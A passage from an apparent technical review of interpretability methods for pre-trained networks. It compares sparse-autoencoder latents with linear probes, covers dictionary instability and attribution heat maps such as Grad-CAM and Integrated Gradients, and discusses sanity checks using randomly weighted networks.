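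If researchers try enough dictionaries, one will beat the ordinary probes on some task by luck. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without latent-based probes among the options. Adding those probes brought no overall improvement, whether training data was plentiful, scarce or unevenly divided between the classes. They also tested cases where some training labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs. There they compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression, and the latent-based probe did no better.

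One of these failures occurred because a latent for the phrase "living room" did not respond to the French phrase. The latent separated English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language.

Weak baselines can hide such problems. Earlier researchers had reported a small advantage for latents when they used each latent's highest value over the whole text instead of its value at the last word. This change raised the share of tasks on which latents beat last-word probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a method designed for raw activations.

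In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on prompts unlike the training data, and the team gave fundamental research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

Probing may not be the fairest test, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary probes already work so well that even the true features might improve on them only slightly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added a second task, *steering*, which pushes a model's activations along a direction to make the model write about a concept. Its 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. Detection scores in the table are AUCs, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

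| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The last two rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that the dictionary often had a suitable latent but the automatic label pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels. However, 0.917 is barely better than the 0.914 reached by a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using the network. The probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the difference was better for steering, as one would expect from Haufe and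 colleagues' argument that a probe's weights need not point along the signal.

Better labelling did not improve steering in that study, but more careful labelling may. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data both to select latents and to describe them, and scored close to a lightweight form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark. This partly restores the case for steering with latents, but relying on labelled data gives up one of the method's main advantages, that it needs no labels.

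*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports the same ranking outside language. Steering directions built from each of 15 dictionaries did better than random directions, but 13 did worse than a direction computed by simply subtracting one average from another.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

The astronomical study also found that changing only the random seed moved a dictionary's steering result by up to 18.4 percentage points. The seed also affects which features a dictionary learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different starting weights. Only 30% of the latents appeared in more than one run.

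The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. Latents from a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so they were not basic building blocks. By combining dictionaries of different sizes, they also showed that a single dictionary is incomplete. The number of latents therefore doesn't tell us how many concepts a pre-trained network contains, because that number depends on the dictionary's size and partly on chance. Leask and colleagues still consider the method potentially useful, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

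Researchers can remove one cause of the instability. Many networks produce *massive activations*, a few values far larger than all the others, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this badly distorts the usual measures. Their dictionaries for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the dominant direction alone accounted for nearly 99.9%. The dictionaries failed to explain a third of the small remainder, where most of the differences between inputs would show.

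TopK is especially vulnerable because it does not penalise large values. One latent can reconstruct the dominant direction, but so can many groups of latents whose other components cancel out, and each training run ends up with a different group. Removing one latent from such a group stops the components cancelling and damages the model's output, so the latent looks important even though it depends on the training run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

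To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in other runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, it also works to exclude from the ranking any latents that point partly along the dominant direction. Neither fix makes the dictionary unique, as the share of all latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

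This problem affects image backbones too. In DINOv2, one direction held 96.2% of the variance. The dictionaries left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the direction before training lowered the 34% only to 33%, so in DINOv2 this fix mainly makes the poor fit visible.

Another fault of TopK is that rephrasing the text can make a latent inactive. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the share of paraphrases on which rare latents stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497. Rare latents often rank barely high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording can push them below the cutoff. An extra training term that protects their rank raised the share by 8.83 percentage points. Tian and colleagues had found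 lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries, but Huang and colleagues found that width made little difference in GPT-2 when they held the number of active latents fixed.

### Using a dictionary to find hypotheses

Most of these comparisons start with a concept chosen in advance, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) that a dictionary can instead suggest concepts nobody would have thought to label. *BehaviorBox* (2025), for example, describes a dictionary trained on representations of words in context and the probabilities that language models gave those words. Its latents pick out narrow kinds of text on which one model does better than another.

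Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. In a dataset for telling human from AI-written text, one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. They later checked and found that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems. But a probe gives one direction for the whole task, while a dictionary breaks the difference between the classes into several parts that a person can inspect separately.

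This kind of search would suit the dog-retina model. Someone could train a dictionary on its backbone's activations and list the latents that differ most between detached and healthy retinas. If one of the top latents responded to the colour cast of a single camera, that would point to a shortcut nobody had labelled, and comparing the clinics' records would confirm or refute it. The search would be less useful for showing that the backbone lacks a feature. Delisle and Tan trained on five million activation vectors and Korznikov and colleagues on 500 million, far more than 2,000 photographs are likely to provide, and the artificial data suggests that dictionaries miss rare features first. If no latent responds to retinal folds, a probe trained on labelled folds may still find them.

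## Drawing heat maps from a transferred model

Unit labels, probes and dictionaries all describe what a network's activations respond to. A doctor looking at one diagnosis may simply want to see which part of the image it came from. An *attribution map* is a heat map that scores each part of an input by its importance to one output. These maps are quick to make and need no labelled concepts. But when researchers checked them against known answers, they found that the maps depended on the pre-training data, on how the last layer was trained, and sometimes more on the image than on the network.

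### Maps drawn from activations alone

The simplest map is a single channel's grid of activations, enlarged and laid over the image, as in Network Dissection. It shows where that unit responded, which is useful if the unit has a reliable label. But the map does not take the output into account, so it can show bright regions even when the head gives the channel a weight of zero and the channel has no effect on the diagnosis. With a frozen backbone, training the head does not change the map, so the map cannot show what the new task depends on.

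Vision transformers offer another kind of map. These networks cut an image into square patches and represent each one by a vector, called a token. In every layer, each token collects information from the others. If the collecting token has a query vector *q* and patch *j* has a key vector *kⱼ*, both with *d* entries, the weight on patch *j* is

Aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ/√d).

The weights add up to 1, and the token receives the sum of the vectors Aⱼvⱼ, where *vⱼ* is a third vector computed from patch *j*. Many of these networks have one extra token that summarises the whole image. Plotting its weights over the patches gives an *attention map*.

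In 2021, Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced DINO, a way of training vision transformers without labels, and found that attention maps from the last layer traced the outlines of the main objects. Transformers trained on labelled images did this much less clearly. This is striking evidence that pre-trained features can be meaningful, because the training used no outlines or object names. But the maps don't show how a decision depends on those features. The network computes the map before it reaches a head, so the map for a given image would be the same with a head for dog breeds as with one for indoor scenes. A patch with a large weight can also contribute little if its *vⱼ* is small.

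Later models had less tidy maps. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that DINOv2 and several other large transformers put strong attention on scattered patches of plain background. The tokens for these patches had unusually large values and held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. The networks were apparently using the tokens of uninformative patches to store this information. When a few spare tokens, called *registers*, were added during training, the networks stored it there instead, and the bright spots disappeared. A network might therefore have relied on the token at a bright spot in the sky, but for information about the whole image rather than about the sky.

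DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, addressed a different fault. Over long training runs, patch features lose local detail even as the model gets better at classifying whole images. Meta added a training term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. How well the maps outline objects therefore depends on details of pre-training that cannot be inferred from classification accuracy.

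### Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients

To connect a map to an output, most methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation or a pixel changes. *Grad-CAM* works on the last convolutional layer. Let *y* be the network's score for one class, and let Aᵏ be the grid of activations of channel *k*, with *Z* positions. The method first gives each channel a weight, which is its average gradient:

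αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

This is very simple for a head like the one in the dog-retina model, which works on channel averages. The gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ = wₖ/Z, where *wₖ* is the head's weight for channel *k*. Before the ReLU, the map's values add up exactly to the head's weighted sum, apart from the constant *b*. The map therefore correctly shows how much each position in the last layer added to the score for detachment.

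The heat map is also coarse. A ResNet-50 turns a 224-pixel image into a final grid of 7 × 7 positions, and the activation at each position can depend on a much larger area than the square it covers on the map. The ReLU removes the positions that counted against detachment from the map. The map shows only the total over 2,048 channels, so a bright square over a fold could come from units that respond to folds or from units that respond to glare at the same place.

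*Integrated Gradients* works on pixels. It compares the image *x* with a baseline *x′*, usually a black image, and gives pixel *i* the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where *f* is the output and α runs from the baseline to the image. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. The method thus divides the difference between the output for this image and the output for a black one among the pixels. A pixel that is itself black gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the diagnosis depends on a black mark.

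A plain *saliency map* plots the size of the gradient at the image itself. It shows which pixels would change the score most if altered very slightly, but it can miss a very important pixel if the score has already levelled off. Grad-CAM adds up contributions in the last layer, Integrated Gradients measures a change from a baseline, and a saliency map measures a slope, so the three can give different maps for the same network and image even when all are calculated correctly.

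### Brain scans with artificial lesions

Usually nobody knows what a correct map would look like. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, made images for which they did know. They took slices from brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five white blobs to each, designed to resemble the bright spots that become more common as the brain ages. In half of the images the blobs were round, and in the other half they were irregular. The network had to tell which type an image contained. Everything that separates the two classes lies inside the blobs, so a good map should highlight them. (They avoided the more natural task of separating healthy from diseased brains because a healthy brain has no lesion for a map to find.)

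They compared two versions of VGG-16, the older backbone also used in the dog-retina study. One started from ImageNet weights. The other had first been trained to predict a person's sex from 24,924 brain slices without lesions. They then trained both versions on the lesion task in five settings, which ranged from training only the first block of convolutional layers, with the rest frozen, to training the whole network. They trained 15 networks for each combination of starting point and setting and kept the most accurate ones.

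To score a map, they counted the *n* pixels inside the lesions, took the *n* highest-scoring pixels on the map, and calculated the share of these that fell inside:

precision = |top *n* pixels ∩ lesion pixels| / *n*.

For comparison, they scored the output of two edge-detecting filters, which use no network, and maps from a network with random weights. They used the 2,371 test images that every trained network classified correctly, so wrong answers could not cause bad maps.

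All the networks passed 90% accuracy except those with only the first block retrained. The networks that started from ImageNet were consistently more accurate than those that started from brain scans, but their maps were not consistently better. When Oliveira and colleagues retrained only the first one or two blocks, the ImageNet networks had worse maps for every method tested. Even with more retraining, ImageNet pre-training gave considerably worse Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation maps in some settings. Some of the Deconvolution maps showed a regular grid in roughly the shape of the brain.

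Networks with higher accuracy tended to have better maps, which helped the ImageNet group. Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy, using five for each combination of starting point and degree of retraining. This time, the networks pre-trained on brain scans had better maps at every degree of retraining. Both groups received the same images, so the difference must come from the networks and not from how visible the lesions were.

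They suggest that features for things like cats and dogs, which have no use in a brain scan, contaminate maps made by passing activations or gradients back through the network. That is plausible, and it fits the finding by Graziani and colleagues that deep ImageNet features suit tissue images badly. They also think the poor maps produced when little of the network was retrained challenge the common view that early layers carry over between kinds of image. This does not seem to follow, because as they describe the procedure, they retrained the early layers first, so the layers still fitted to ImageNet at that stage were the deep ones.

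Because the ImageNet group was more accurate overall, matching networks by accuracy probably selects its weaker runs and the other group's stronger runs. Weaker runs may have worse maps for reasons unrelated to ImageNet. Someone with a real task would also use the most accurate network available rather than one matched for accuracy. Finally, both groups were pre-trained, so the result is about which data to pre-train on and does not show whether pre-training helps or harms maps compared with training from random weights.

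The benchmark treats all background pixels as irrelevant. This is slightly too strict, because a network may use them as suppressors to subtract the brain's own texture from a lesion, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. Regardless of this flaw, the most worrying result is that the precision of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even for the same method and among correctly classified images. A doctor with one map for one patient therefore could not rely on it just because the method's average precision was high.

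### Highlighting whatever stands out

Lesions are bright and have clear edges, so a map might find them only because they stand out. Several members of the same group tested this in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and varied how often a translucent watermark appeared on each. In one version of the training data, the watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In a second, it was on half of each. In a third, no picture had it.

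The first group of networks used the watermark as a clue. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both. A reliable map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the first group than in the second.

Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, and compared this ratio across five heat-map methods, including Integrated Gradients. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks, and they looked much like the output of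 an edge detector applied to the photograph.

An earlier, well-known study found a photographer's watermark highlighted on a heat map and concluded that the classifier was using it to recognise horses. That may have been correct, but these results suggest the watermark would probably have been highlighted even if the classifier had not used it. The later experiment was limited because it did not include Grad-CAM and used absolute importance, which discards whether a region counted for or against a class. The network can still affect the map, since Oliveira and colleagues found clear differences between networks on identical images. Even so, the results suggest that a bright region over something conspicuous is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

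A heat map of the dog-retina model might highlight a sharp-edged fold that has no effect on the diagnosis. It might also fail to show that the model uses a camera's colour cast as a shortcut, because the cast covers the whole photograph and no region would stand out.

### Two heads with the same predictions

A heat map from a transferred model also depends on the head. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained different heads on frozen pre-trained backbones and compared the maps. The maps differed because of how most classifiers turn scores into probabilities.

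Let *a* be the backbone's activations for an image, and let each class *c* have a weight vector w꜀. The class's score is w꜀ · a, and the softmax gives it the probability:

p꜀ = exp(w꜀ · a) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · a).

Now add the same vector Δ to the weights of every class. Each score rises by Δ · a, so the numerator and every term in the denominator are multiplied by exp(Δ · a), which cancels:

exp(w꜀ · a + Δ · a) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · a + Δ · a) = exp(w꜀ · a) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · a).

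The two heads give identical probabilities for every image. They therefore have the same *cross-entropy*, the usual training loss, which depends only on the probability given to the correct class, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. But most attribution methods explain the score w꜀ · a, which differs between the two heads.

Suppose a backbone has two units, one for horns and one for grass, both with an activation of 1. The head's weights are (2, 0) for "bighorn sheep" and (0, 0) for "other", so the scores are 2 and 0, and the probability of a bighorn is 0.88. Adding Δ = (0, 3) to both weight vectors gives (2, 3) and (0, 3). The scores become 5 and 3, but the probability is still 0.88. Horns account for the whole bighorn score in the first head, but grass accounts for three fifths of it in the second, so a heat map of the second head's bighorn score would highlight the meadow.

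Gairola and colleagues show the same thing with a real network. They place images of different classes in a grid and measure what share of the positive importance for a class falls on the image of that class. They calculate importance with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Two heads that made identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

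*Binary cross-entropy* reduces the problem because it scores each class separately. It puts every class's score through the function σ and penalises any class that is absent but gets a high value:

L = −Σ꜀ [t꜀ log σ(y꜀) + (1 − t꜀) log(1 − σ(y꜀))],

where y꜀ is the score for class *c*, and t꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In the example, the shift raises the score for "other" from 0 to 3, and the penalty for that class goes up from 0.69 to 3.05. A head trained this way has to keep the scores of absent classes low, so it has a reason to give positive weight only to features that are specific to a class.

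The table lists grid scores for LRP maps of four ResNet-50 backbones, each with a single-layer head. MoCo v2 and BYOL, like DINO, are trained without labels.

| Backbone | Head trained with cross-entropy | Head trained with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

The backbone in each row is the same, and the head has fewer than a tenth of the model's weights. In three vision transformers, changing the loss raised localisation by 0.4 to 15.7 points, depending on the backbone and the method, and changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the head is trained affects map quality more than the choice of pre-training does. Grad-CAM did not improve consistently for ordinary networks. Heads with two or three B-cos layers improved the maps further, but on ImageNet, adding ordinary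 layers instead lowered the grid score.

These results suggest that a map does not depend on the backbone alone. Gairola and colleagues write that, with a single-layer head, a map is a weighted sum of the maps for individual backbone units and so directly reflects how interpretable the backbone is. But the weights come from the head. DINO would have looked mediocre if only the first column had been tested, and a comparison between two backbones could easily come out differently with another loss. A map can also localise well without being faithful. If a classifier uses grass to recognise sheep, its map should include the grass.

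One can avoid this particular ambiguity without retraining by mapping the difference between two classes' scores instead of a single score, because adding Δ to all the weights does not change that difference. In the example, both heads then give (2, 0), and only the horns matter. Applying a gradient method to the probability instead of the score also works, since the two heads compute the same probability for every image. The dog-retina model does not have the problem in this form because it has one output and uses σ, so adding anything to its weights changes its predictions. A head with a softmax and two outputs, "healthy" and "detached", would have the problem.

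### A ResNet-50 with and without pre-training

Testing whether pre-training itself improves maps requires a comparison with a network trained from random weights. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) include one in a larger study, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained 11 networks on three sets of images: cats and dogs, chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19, and chest X-rays for finding a collapsed lung. For each set, they had masks marking the animal or the diseased area. They made maps with five methods and scored them with two measures, including the precision measure that Oliveira and colleagues used.

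Larger networks did not reliably produce better heat maps. Of 90 statistical tests on size, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network ranked first in only 11 of them. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly found that bigger vision models do not have more interpretable units.

Of the 60 tests of pre-training, 30 found a significant difference. The pre-trained network did better in 15 of those, and the network trained from scratch did as well or better in the other 15. This even split combines two very different comparisons, so it isn't clear evidence that pre-training makes no difference. Half of the tests involved a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on chest X-rays, and that network failed to converge on two of the three tasks. Cedro and Chlebus advise against treating those results as main evidence.

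The other half compared a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned with one trained from random weights. Of these 30 tests, 12 found a significant difference. The pre-trained network did better in eight, the other did better in three, and one was a tie. The table gives the precision scores for two methods. Its second column gives the share of the image inside the mask, which is about what a map that ranked the pixels at random would score.

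| Images | Share inside mask | Grad-CAM, from scratch | Grad-CAM, pre-trained | Saliency, from scratch | Saliency, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pre-training helped most with cats and dogs, where it did better in all four significant comparisons. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so this network had already trained on similar images, as had the network that Oliveira and colleagues pre-trained on brain scans. On the COVID-19 images, pre-training improved the Grad-CAM maps but made the saliency maps worse. For collapsed lungs, neither network's maps were much better than chance, even though pre-training raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.87. The target areas are tiny, so a slightly misplaced map could score zero, but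 it is also possible that both networks were relying on something other than the collapsed lung.

The gains are modest. Even at the best score in the table, 0.46, more than half of the top-ranked pixels lay outside the animal. The tests compared 600 maps from each kind of network, but these came from only three training runs, and maps from the same run are not independent, so the evidence for pre-training is probably weaker than the significance levels suggest. A second finding also favours pre-training. Randomising some of the layers changed the pre-trained network's maps more, which suggests that they depended more on what the network had learned.

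Together with the brain scans, this makes it likely that pre-training can improve heat maps when the pre-training images resemble the new ones. There is little reason to expect an improvement for images unlike anything in ImageNet, such as photographs of retinas.

### A limit on what maps can show

Better training might improve maps, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for some questions about how a model behaves, inferring the answer from the scores of a whole class of methods is no better than random guessing. These methods are complete and also *linear*, which means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties. The result holds for any sufficiently flexible class of models, including neural networks.

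A model with a single input shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this difference, so the single input gets a score of 1 in both models. But raising the input slightly, to 1.1, raises *f* to 1.1 and lowers *g* to 0.88. A positive score therefore doesn't show whether a higher input would raise or lower the output. With many inputs the scores carry more information, but a flexible network's output can still vary nonlinearly between the baseline and the image in ways that the scores don't show.

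Such a map can still be correct despite the theorem. The score of 1 correctly gives how much the output differs from the baseline. But it is a poor guide to what happens near the image, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether a classifier relies on a watermark or what would change a decision. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and the scores reveal it. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, which is not complete in general, but Grad-CAM may not do better.

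Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, once the question is specific, running the model many times on altered inputs can do better than SHAP or Integrated Gradients. In the example, evaluating both functions at 1.1 is enough to answer the question. For the dog-retina model, one could correct the colour cast in a few hundred photographs and count how many diagnoses change. This takes more computation than drawing one map, and somebody must decide beforehand what to alter, but the result answers the question directly.

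Attribution methods can also score groups of pixels instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, in which ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain just one group of correlated inputs. This condition is realistic for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. The paper also has a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups, and uses it to motivate a network built to predict from groups of features.

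## Repeating the reading on an untrained network

Photographs and sentences already have a lot of structure, and layers with random weights preserve much of it. Pre-training may therefore contribute little to a nameable unit or an accurate probe. To test this, a researcher can repeat the analysis on a *null model*, usually a network with the same architecture but random weights, and attribute only the difference in results to pre-training. Some heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders give surprisingly similar results on both networks.

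### Subtracting what random weights can do

As an invented example, suppose that half of the photographs in the dog-retina study show a fold, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A linear probe on the pre-trained backbone gets 80% right on new dogs. The researcher then gives a copy of the backbone random weights, trains a new probe on its activations and gets 68%. The first probe is 30 points above chance, but a probe can get 18 of those points without any training of the backbone, so pre-training can account for at most the other 12.

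Pre-trained features may account for less than the full gap between the two networks, because random layers also scramble some of the information in a photograph. If a probe scored 74% on the raw pixels and 68% on the random network, a backbone that had only learned to preserve the information in the pixels would still beat the random network by six points.

Anything fitted to the activations, such as a probe, a dictionary or a head, has to be fitted again on the random network. Otherwise the random network does badly only because the old probe doesn't suit its activations. Random weights on an unrealistic scale can also make the null model too easy to beat.

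If the backbone has been fine-tuned, a better result than on an untrained network shows only that some training mattered, possibly just the training on the new task. Isolating the effect of pre-training requires a comparison with a network trained on the new task from random weights, like those in LaViSE and in Cedro and Chlebus.

### Heat maps after randomising the weights

The best-known use of this test is in Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained networks, including an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, with random ones, working down from the output until no learned weights remained. After each step they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. In a third, they trained a network on shuffled labels until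 it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

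After several blocks of weights were randomized, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same rapid fall. Someone who looks only at a region's brightness could therefore mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

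The outline survives because Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also showed how convolution alone can produce outlines, using a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even though the network has learned nothing.

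The test became a standard check for new methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses it. But critics have found problems with relying on either a passing or a failing result.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail this test because of the images used. If a picture contains only a digit, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both photographs for a random one. It also highlighted both for the pre-trained network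 before fine-tuning, as expected, since that network had not learned which photograph mattered.

The brain-scan benchmark supports their point. Oliveira and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps of the same images differed between networks with different pre-training. This would be impossible if the method always ignored the weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a pass can be just as misleading. The test often measures the similarity of two maps, A and B, with a score called SSIM, which includes the factor

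(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If A and B are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and returned random pixels would therefore pass with one of the best possible marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

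Binder and colleagues also argue that a good saliency map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. The network still computes *g(φ(x))*, where *φ* is the part that keeps its learned weights and *g* is the randomised part. If *φ* does not respond to a patch of the image, such as part of a lake, no choice of *g* can make the output depend on that patch, so a correct map leaves it dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip layers also carry signals past the random weights, and the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

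This argument doesn't apply to a map that stays the same when every layer is random, because then *φ* has no learned weights left. Such a map may stay the same because the object stands out in the image anyway, as Yona and Greenfeld argue. Either way, a map that a random network can reproduce is no evidence of what pre-training taught the network, even if the map is correct.

### Sparse features in random language models

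Korznikov and colleagues weakened the dictionary but left the language model unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned little or nothing.

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of research models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a vector called its *embedding*, then passes the embeddings through its layers. The researchers compared five versions of each model.

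| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, on the learned scale |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, on the learned scale | Random, on the learned scale |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random noise every time a token appears | Learned |

"On the learned scale" means they drew each matrix of random weights with the same mean and variance as the corresponding trained matrix. A token always has the same embedding in the first four versions, but in the control it has a different one each time, so the model has no information about which words are in the text.

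For each version, they trained TopK dictionaries on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 active latents at a time and 64 times as many latents as units. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. This task is called *fuzzing*, and the score is the AUC of the model's judgements.

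In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The usual measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, so there is little reason to think size alone would fix the problem. Training the dictionaries on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two model sizes tested.

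The random versions had no learned layers, but each token kept a stable identity, and their latents were about as easy to describe as the trained model's. The control had all the learned layers, but its tokens had no stable identity and its latents were nearly impossible to describe. In this setting, the labelling score seems to depend more on whether each token has a stable identity than on anything the layers learned.

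### What separated trained from random

Individual latents help explain the scores. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the top examples for one latent all contain the word "trainers", but are about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. In a random model that kept its embeddings, another latent responds to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Latents like these can be easy to predict because a reader only has to spot a piece of text. The trained model also has such latents, including one that responds mainly to "Security".

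To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If *pₜ* is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. So latents in the later layers of a trained model respond to many different words, as one would expect of a feature for a subject or an idea, while those in a random model mostly respond to one or a few tokens.

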